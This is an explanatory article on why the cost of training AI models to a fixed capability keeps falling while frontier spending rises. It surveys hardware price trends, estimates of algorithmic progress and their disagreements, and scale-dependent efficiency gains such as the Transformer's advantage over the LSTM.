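# Falling AI training costs and the investment needed for AGI

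## What it means for AI training to get cheaper

Training is the stage in which an AI model acquires its abilities by processing large amounts of data. Training a model with a given level of ability gets cheaper each year because researchers find methods that need less computing and chipmakers sell more computing per dollar. As a result, a small company can sometimes afford to train a model that only a large company could have afforded a few years earlier.

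The heads of the leading AI companies nevertheless expect to need far more money. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to make AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", a higher standard than AGI as defined here. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also expects investment to keep growing, both before AGI is reached and afterwards.

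The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability is falling, while the amount that companies choose to spend on the most capable model they can build is rising. These are different quantities, so both claims can be true. People often confuse both with the price of using a finished model.

### What a training run consumes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During a training run, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the error. This repeats over trillions of fragments. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A run's total is its training compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 2.1 × 10²⁵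 for GPT-4 (2023) and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Grok 4's training run is the largest whose size outsiders know. Newer runs may well be larger, but developers often don't publish enough to tell.

A run of this kind occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and also needs electricity, data and skilled staff. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* broke down the development cost of models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, including the computing for experiments. Hardware made up 47–67% of the cost, research staff 29–49% and energy only 2–6%, so the total depends far more on the price of chips than on the price of electricity.

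Pretraining, the long first stage of training, uses general text. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to mathematical problems. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computing while they work out an answer, although larger pretraining runs still help.

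The final training run, which produces the released model, is only part of what a developer pays for. Research compute includes that run as well as experiments, data generation, and runs that fail or never become products. Amodei makes this distinction about the $6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for one model, a figure that excludes the research behind it. Developers also pay for inference, which is running the trained model for customers or inside the company. The final run is a one-time cost for each model, while inference costs more as use grows and usually brings in revenue. Company figures do not always separate these items. For example, Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, which covers Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, divides compute spending only into R&D and non-R&D.

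### The cost of a fixed capability

The cost of training a model that reaches capability k at time t is:

**cost(k, t) = F(k) × p(t) / A(t)**

F(k) is the number of operations needed to reach k with a fixed set of reference methods, such as those of 2020. The price of one operation at time t is p(t). A(t) is the efficiency gain from better methods and data since the reference date. It starts at 1 and reaches 10 when developers need only a tenth of the original operations.

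This identity is a simple case of a model by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, hardware price-performance converts an investment of i dollars into a budget of b operations, and algorithmic efficiency converts b into performance. Both conversions improve with time. The identity also assumes that every operation costs the same, so that b = i / p(t), and that better methods act exactly like a bigger budget, so that performance depends only on A(t) × b, which is called effective compute. Reaching k takes F(k) of effective compute, so A(t) × i / p(t) = F(k), and solving for i gives the cost.

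The assumption about methods is the less realistic of the two. It implies that a single efficiency figure applies to runs of every size, but some innovations save proportionally more in large runs than in small ones. For those innovations, A depends on k as well as t.

Pilz and colleagues give enough numbers for a rough check. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5, at least a 200-fold drop. Over those four years, hardware price-performance that doubled every two years would account for a factor of 4. The compute requirement halved about every nine months, which accounts for a factor of about 40. Multiplying the two gives a drop of roughly 160-fold, which is close to the actual drop, given that both rates are averages over longer periods.

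The identity holds k fixed, but developers choose how capable a model to build. Frontier spending, meaning what the leading companies spend to build their most capable models, depends on that choice. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer, including those with the largest budgets, gets more performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

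An example with round numbers shows how the two quantities diverge. Suppose a frontier run costs $100 million today and better methods cut the required compute by a factor of three each year. That factor is only illustrative, since estimates vary widely. For the other two rates, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year and the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5 times a year.

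| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching today's frontier model | $100 million | $22 million | $5 million |
| Spending on the newest frontier model | $100 million | $350 million | $1.2 billion |
| Effective compute of the newest frontier model (today = 1) | 1 | 16 | 245 |

A company that held its budget at $100 million would still have about 20 times today's effective compute after two years. The leader would have about 12 times as much as that company, which is the ratio of their budgets. If everyone has the same methods and pays the same prices, A and p cancel out, and cheaper training does not narrow the gap. Pilz and colleagues note an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget would barely improve their accuracy.

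The early GPT models followed this pattern. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, gives an outside estimate of over $4.6 million for training GPT-3. Two years after GPT-3's release, according to Pilz and colleagues, Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. OpenAI meanwhile moved on to GPT-4, which Altman said cost "more than" $100 million. Company-wide spending has also risen. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Amodei attributes this to the value of smarter models, which is so high that companies put every saving back into training them.

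Amodei points out that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks, and cost users about a tenth as much. Improvements in training often make models cheaper to run as well. But a low price per query is poor evidence of what a model cost to train, because developers can spread a large training bill over many users.

### Compute multipliers and where they come from

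A compute multiplier is the factor by which an innovation cuts the compute needed for the same result. In Amodei's example, a model that costs $10 million to train solves 40% of the tasks in a coding test, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. After an innovation with a 2x multiplier, the same scores cost $5 million and $50 million. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, often small ones (about 1.2x), sometimes medium-sized ones (about 2x) and occasionally very large ones (about 10x). If the multipliers are independent, four of 1.2x combine to slightly more than 2x, and ten combine to about 6x. Amodei says that new hardware also lowers the cost of reaching a given score. In the identity above, cheaper hardware belongs in p and better methods in A, so that no gain is counted twice.

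Researchers also call the multiplier a compute-equivalent gain, and they can measure it directly. For Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, researchers added one improvement at a time to a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and calculated how much extra compute the unimproved version would have needed to predict text equally well.

The most familiar way to make training cheaper is to change a model's architecture. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists the innovations used in two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Its architecture category includes changes to layers, to activation functions and to how a model keeps track of word positions. DeepSeek-V3 uses a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each fragment of text, so a large model needs far fewer operations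 than its size suggests. The paper also has a category for scaling-law experiments, which developers use to decide how to allocate a compute budget as models grow.

Lower numerical precision leaves the number of operations unchanged but makes each one cheaper. Chips can do arithmetic faster when each number takes up fewer bits, but rounding errors can spoil the training. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 4-bit method with accuracy comparable to 8-bit training. The 4-bit format offers two to three times the arithmetic speed and halves memory use. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares such recipes on models of up to 30 billion parameters and reports a better one, still measured by how far it falls short of 16-bit training. Strictly, making each operation cheaper lowers p, but most authors count lower precision as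 a multiplier because it comes from a change in method.

Data may matter more than either. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that combined the best-known public model recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The researchers trained small models on the combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data gave a multiplier of 12.0x and better model recipes gave 3.7x. Multiplying the two gives about 44x, but the joint improvement was only about 15x over six years (1.57x a year). Multiplying gains that were measured separately can thus overstate A(t) considerably. The experiment also went no higher than 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of times less than Grok 4. The researchers suspect that careful data selection helps large models less, and that model research was valuable mainly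 for making very large runs possible.

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. Distillation lowers the cost of catching up, but someone must first pay to train the stronger model.

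Post-training can improve a model as much as a large increase in training compute would, for little money. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training. Later gains came from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed on the order of 10x more pretraining to match o1, the company's first reasoning model, on three science and mathematics tests. Part of that saving is offset, though, because a model that reasons at length uses more computing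 for each question.

### Hardware prices and the growth of training compute

The price of an operation, p(t), falls more slowly than you might expect from the better multipliers. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Since 2023, this ratio has grown about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. An older Epoch AI study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found a doubling time of 2.07 years for the chips that machine-learning researchers typically used.

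The improvement has been uneven. It ran at 6% a year until mid-2024, then at roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but does about 200 times the work.

Three features of the 49% figure limit what we can infer from it about p. It uses the peak speed on each chip's specification sheet, which real training runs don't reach. It includes only the price of the chips, not the servers and buildings around them. And it adjusts for precision by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that runs exactly twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8 gets the same score for both. The 49% therefore leaves out most of the saving from lower precision. Buyers also face different prices. Google gets its TPU v6e at close to manufacturing cost, and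 at that price the chip delivers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average chip sold in late 2025, when most of the money went to Nvidia, which has higher margins.

Training compute grows both because each dollar buys more computing and because developers spend more dollars. A figure for hardware improvement makes it possible to separate the two. In 2024 Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave Meyer the estimate that became standard. Compute for the most capable models was growing fourfold a year and hardware efficiency 1.3-fold, so cost had to grow by a factor of 4 / 1.3, or about 3, each year.

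Both rates have since gone up. Epoch AI's current dashboard estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year and training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, which is close enough to 5 given that the hardware trend starts only in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, where growth rates add instead of multiplying, cheaper hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth in compute, up from about a fifth in the 2024 estimate, and higher spending accounts for the rest. When Epoch AI's earlier cost study spread the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life, it found slower growth in costs over a longer period, 2.4 times a year from 2016.

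Growth in training compute can also be divided into growth in the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* reports that the number of chips is growing by a factor of 1.69 a year, training time by 1.53 and chip speed by 1.41. Of the three, training time is closest to its limit. At its current rate, run length would rise from three months to more than sixteen in four years, and a run's methods and chips would be out of date by the time it finished. If runs stop getting longer, developers who want to keep compute growing at the same pace will have to buy or rent chips faster than they do now.

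## How fast the training cost of a given capability is falling

Researchers can measure directly how fast chips improve because chips have prices. The efficiency term in the cost identity, A(t), has to be inferred, since it has no price, by comparing how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same ability. Researchers usually call its growth algorithmic progress, although better data contributes to it too.

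Algorithmic progress of 3x a year means a model with the same ability needs a third of the training compute one year later. Some authors give a halving time instead. If the compute requirement halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year. A halving time of eight months corresponds to 2.8x a year, six months to 4x and two months to 64x.

### Tracking the least compute that reaches a level

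The simpler method uses each model's training compute, score on some test and release date. The researcher picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and then adds each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models, with compute plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, gives the rate of progress. For example, if the first model used 10²⁴ FLOP, another used 3 × 10²³ six months later, and a third used 10²³ a year after the first, the compute needed is falling by a factor of ten a year.

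*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early result of this kind from image recognition. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012.

This method requires very few assumptions, but the slope of each line usually depends on a handful of models, and the result depends on the chosen score. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied it to ten overlapping bands of ability and got rates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. They considered the method quite unreliable.

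Each line also starts from whichever model reached the level first, so if that model was trained inefficiently, the line exaggerates how much methods improved afterward. OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The two companies had probably trained with different efficiency all along. Methods did not improve fivefold in a month in the summer of 2025, a pace that would compound to a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

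### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and credit the rest to better methods and data. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The higher score must therefore have come from something other than extra compute.

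To turn those points into a compute multiplier, you need to know how much scores rise with more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey from February 2026, estimates this from OpenAI's other GPT models (excluding reasoning models), whose MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute. The compute at which that trend reaches gpt-oss-20b's score is what the older approach would have needed. Averaged over the five years between the two models, the compute saving is 2x to 5x a year.

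Over five years, 2x a year compounds to 32x and 5x a year to about 3,100x. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so matching gpt-oss-20b by scaling alone would have taken between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, or from half of GPT-4's training compute to twice Grok 4's. The curve overstates what compute alone can do, because OpenAI also improved its methods between the models on it, and this makes progress look slower than it was. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and uses more compute for each answer, which makes its training look more efficient.

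A full statistical model applies the same reasoning to hundreds of AI models, estimating the effects of compute and release date together. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that researchers using this method don't have to choose a score, because the fit averages over many levels of performance. But they need a lot of good data, which is scarce, and they have to assume a formula that is unlikely to be exactly right.

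Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues started from a standard scaling law for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

**L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β**

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other constants come from the fit. The researchers assumed that a year of progress has the same effect as a larger model and more data, so they multiplied N by e^(g₁t) and D by e^(g₂t), where t is the number of years since a reference date. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add together, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g₁ + g₂) years.

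### The main estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' loss on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older text collection. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year (1.8 to 6.3). Epoch AI recalculated the interval for the yearly fall with updated data and got a wider one, 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

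This became the standard figure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study's range of roughly 2x to 6x a year. It is now mainly of historical interest because the study's data end in 2023, before the first reasoning models, and the study excludes post-training by design.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of "maybe ~4x/year". He gave no data for it, though he can see Anthropic's internal results.

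Ho, Denain and colleagues set out to cover newer models. Leading models soon get nearly every question right on any one test, so few tests can track progress for long. The researchers combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale, on the assumption that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then described the capability C of a model trained with F operations as

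**C = k × ln F + b**

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k required models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

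Because k is in an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the confidence intervals for the three families run from 1x to 50x. The researchers trusted the Llama 3.1 result least but had no strong reason to drop it. A simple regression on all the models gave 20x (95% interval 7x to 40x), but it cannot easily separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods, because both grew over the same years.

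The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Scher tracked the least compute used to reach each of a series of scores on an index of several benchmarks between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by about 60x a year when he averaged the slopes with weights he chose himself, and by 16x a year at the median slope. The rate at one score was about 30,000x. The median is less sensitive to such outliers, so 16x is the safer summary of his data. Scher expected a rate of 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

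Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study and of *A Rosetta Stone*, also wrote the Epoch AI survey. The error bars of the estimates he collected range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. His best guess, counting all training compute including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He adds that the number could change from one day to the next. Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, includes no later estimate of the yearly rate.

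The newest estimate is lower, at about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. Tadepalli (2026) reached it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by averaging four earlier estimates. He was studying how cheaply AI could do research work, so he gave half the weight to an estimate of the falling cost of running models. That estimate, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), attributes about 3x a year of the fall in prices to better algorithms. The other three estimates concern training and average about 2x a year. One of them lowers that average because it counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale.

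### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each author counts as progress.

| Estimate | Data | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Pretraining only | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x (95%) |
| Amodei | None given | Not specified | 4x | None given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mainly models from 2023 on | Mostly pretraining, without distilled models | 6x | 1x–50x across model families |
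| Epoch AI survey | Published estimates and judgement | All training | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |
| MIRI (Scher) | Models from 2023–2025 | Catching up by any means | 16x (median) or 60x (weighted mean) | 2x–200x (80%) around his own guess of 20x |
| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates | Half training, half running models | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |

Post-training is the largest omission. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they spend on it, so outsiders can't work out a trend. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has informally put post-training gains at 3x a year, without explaining the figure. If pretraining and post-training each improved 3x a year and the gains multiplied, the total would be 9x a year, close to Ho's best guess. But gains that researchers measure separately often overlap, so the agreement is weak evidence.

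Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs, makes a developer's methods look very efficient because the developer reports only the small model's compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, while Scher counted them because developers who are catching up do use stronger models. Including them in *A Rosetta Stone* made little difference, changing the estimate from 6x to about 5x. However, it was not always possible to tell which models were distilled, because companies often keep this secret.

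Secrecy about compute matters more. Epoch AI and others must estimate the training compute of many closed models, and researchers drop a model from the data when the estimate is too uncertain. If a dropped model was the first to reach some score with little compute, the line for that score starts from a model that used more, and progress looks faster than it was.

Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make scores rise faster than real ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks for which leading companies publish their results with those for which they do not. Models did slightly better on the published ones, by 0.12 units on a scale where the best models gain 0.55 units a year, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning probably inflates the estimates a little, but it cannot account for most of the measured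 progress.

A rough plausibility check also counts against the high figures. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at 10x a year, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold between them. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. He thinks better data, and innovations that save more in larger runs, explain much of the discrepancy, but he is not convinced that they explain all of it.

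### Whitfill's objection

Most of these estimation methods treat all companies as having equally good training methods and data at any given time. The formula of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, makes efficiency depend only on the date. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) showed that this assumption can bias the result, because companies choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

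His argument is easiest to follow for data alone. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly fall in loss that the fit attributes to the date, divided by β, the effect of more data on loss. Suppose the companies with the best methods also have the largest datasets. The fit then attributes some of the effect of their methods to their data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. But a company with better methods might use less data, because it can already beat its rivals. In that case, the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate is too high.

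Whitfill had some evidence for the second case. Experiments that vary the amount of data but keep the methods fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. On a first pass, this means the study overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. The halving time would then be nine times longer, over six years instead of 8.4 months, and the compute requirement would fall by only about 10% a year (1.1x progress).

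Whitfill called this very much a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. In Whitfill's simulations, the standard method could give estimates that were too low or too high. When he set the true growth rate at 45% a year, it gave 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether companies with better methods used more data or less.

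In the Epoch AI survey, Ho accepts that the objection could be devastating for his 2024 paper. He still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because different approaches, Amodei's figure and cases such as gpt-oss-20b all support it. Most of the approaches rely on the same kind of data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *A Rosetta Stone* answers part of the objection by estimating the effect of compute within families of models that share the same methods, but this estimate uses only twelve models.

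*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) addressed the problem more directly by estimating a separate level of efficiency for each major developer. It covered 809 non-reasoning models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Whitfill's premise was right. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

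After accounting for those differences, progress shared by all developers still cut the compute requirement 7.5-fold between the first and last periods in the data. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5x a year. That is well above 1.1x a year, but the result is fragile. All of the gain came by the middle period, and among the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain was only about twofold and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

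In the same data, the compute that major developers needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, from a Google model to a much smaller one from Nvidia. Mertens and colleagues attribute about half of that improvement (on a logarithmic scale) to differences between the companies. A trend based only on the models that reached the score with the least compute would therefore wrongly count Nvidia's advantage over Google as progress over time.

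Whitfill recommends experiments, in which researchers choose the methods and the compute themselves, so companies' choices cannot distort the result. The few that exist give lower rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that imply about 2.2x a year for models trained with 10²³ FLOP, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that found 1.57x. Both papers used training runs far smaller than those of leading models, and neither measured gains from post-training, so they probably understate the total rate.

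### Which range to use

The evidence best supports a rate of 2x to 4x a year for pretraining alone. The 2024 study, the estimate from Mertens and colleagues and the larger of the two experimental figures all fall in that range. Including post-training raises the rate, but nobody has a good measurement of how much. Ho's best guess of 10x, with an interval of 2x to 50x, is reasonable for matching a model's benchmark scores by any available means.

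The choice has a large effect on costs. The table starts from a training run that costs $100 million today and assumes that chip performance per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 a year.

| Algorithmic progress | Cost of matching the model after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | $34 million | $11 million |
| 3x a year | $22 million | $5 million |
| 10x a year | $7 million | $450,000 |
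| 50x a year | $1.3 million | $18,000 |

The higher rates apply mainly to companies that are catching up, because they can train on a stronger model's outputs and already know the goal is achievable. A company building the most capable model yet has no stronger model to learn from, so the lower half of the range is a better guide to what it can achieve with its budget.

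## Why some efficiency gains appear only in large training runs

Some innovations save proportionally more in large training runs, so a developer has to spend heavily to get the full saving. The rates above don't reflect this, because they apply the same proportional saving to every developer, whatever the size of its training run.

This complicates any comparison between falling costs and rising budgets. A company that froze its budget could still get the whole yearly gain if methods improved at the same rate regardless of spending. But if part of the measured gain appears only because training runs keep growing, the company would lose that part.

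### A parallel shift or a steeper curve

For one family of models, the loss L usually falls with training compute C along a power law:

**L = E + K / C^κ**

As before, E is the unavoidable error, and the exponent κ sets how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. On logarithmic axes, the reducible part of the loss, L − E, is a downward-sloping straight line. An innovation that lowers K and leaves κ unchanged shifts this line sideways, so the compute multiplier is the same for a run of any size. A scale-dependent innovation raises κ, which makes the line steeper, so the gap between the old and new lines widens as runs grow.

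Suppose a newer method reaches some loss with C operations and the older method needs g times as many. Setting the two losses equal and solving for g gives

**g(C) = c × C^(κ_new/κ_old − 1)**

where c is a constant. With equal exponents, g is simply c. If κ_new is 1.4 times κ_old, g grows as C^0.4, and a method that saves 5x in one run saves about 80x in a run a thousand times larger.

When an architecture's advantage grows with scale, the growth can look like a series of new inventions. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers switch to a better architecture in 2018, and its advantage over the old one is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. Even if nobody invents anything else in those seven years, a statistical model that assumes the advantage is the same at every scale will show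 a further tenfold of algorithmic progress. The gain is real, but developers got it by buying more compute.

### The LSTM and the Transformer

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tests this idea most directly. It compares the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory), which the Transformer began to replace in 2017. An LSTM reads text one fragment at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer can relate each fragment directly to every earlier one.

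The researchers first tested smaller refinements on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters, cut it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word positions cut it by a factor of 1.44. Some other changes made almost no difference.

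Four refinements made since 2017 saved less together than their separate gains suggest. Multiplying those gains predicts that a Transformer with all four would be 3.55 times as efficient as one with none, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, so testing it there would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

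They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a line to the best results for each architecture. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. The lines for Transformers with and without the four refinements were almost parallel, so the refinements helped small and large runs about equally.

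The paper identifies one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised increasing the amount of text more slowly than the size of the model. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow in equal proportion. The older rule wasted little compute in small runs but more as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues used published scaling laws to calculate the gain from this correction, known as Chinchilla rebalancing. They assumed that developers had followed the older rule until 2022, though for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule the developer used.

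### How much of the total depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to the compute of later models and added a 2x gain for mixture of experts, as estimated in other studies. The total gain depends on the year and the version of the paper. Epoch AI cites a gain of over 20,000x, which matches the first version's estimate for 2025. The revised version reports 3,360x for 2023.

| Efficiency gain over an LSTM | Switch to the Transformer | Chinchilla rebalancing | Everything else | Total |
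|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2025 compute | 846x | nearly 10x | about 2.5x | 21,400x |
| First version, 2023 compute | 725x | 3.7x | 2.6x | 6,930x |
| Revised version, 2023 compute | 352x | 3.7x | 2.6x | 3,360x |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up about 90% of the total in every row. "Everything else" includes the assumed 2x for mixture of experts, which leaves about 1.3x for all the other refinements. The first version's total for 2023 works out at 2.23x a year since 2012, the rate Epoch AI quotes for runs of about 10²³ FLOP, and the revised total at about 2.1x.

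"2023 compute" here means about 10²² FLOP, a figure taken from the trend across all notable models. GPT-4 used more than a thousand times as much. If the same scaling trends continue to that level, the Transformer's advantage is even larger in the largest training runs.

Efficiency gains were far smaller in small training runs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, compares the first version's 21,400x gain with the 155x developers would have gained if they had kept every run at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over eight years, that is 1.9x a year instead of 3.5x, and nearly all of the 155x comes from the switch to the Transformer.

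The choice of reference model matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at the assumed 2x relative to ordinary Transformers. Since nobody would now build a large LSTM, a developer can't use a high rate measured against LSTMs to predict how much cheaper its next model will be.

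### How far the lines can stretch

The paper's main weakness is extrapolation. Its experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so an estimate for 10²³ FLOP requires extending the trend lines by at least five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in slope produces a large error in the estimate. The Transformer's advantage at 10²³ FLOP is about 14,000x if it grows 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, but about 4,400x if it grows 2.2-fold.

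The revision shows how sensitive the extrapolation is to small changes in the measurements. The Transformer's measured advantage rose slightly at both loss levels that the paper compares, to 7.9x and 29x. But the advantage grew a little less between the two levels than in the earlier measurements, and the extrapolated gain from switching to the Transformer fell by about half, from 725x to 352x.

The extrapolation is more reliable over shorter distances. At 2017 compute levels, it gives an advantage of about 77x, close to the 60x that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed to the Transformer in their 2024 study. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether architecture changes the slope. Droppo and Elibol found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models, while several other groups found similar slopes across architectures.

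Estimates for newer methods also conflict. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) derives a scaling law in which the gain depends on compute and exceeds 7x at 10²² FLOP. To test this, the researchers trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters at a time. It slightly outperformed an ordinary 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text with about seven times the compute. If the gain keeps growing with compute, the share of progress that depends on scale is even larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

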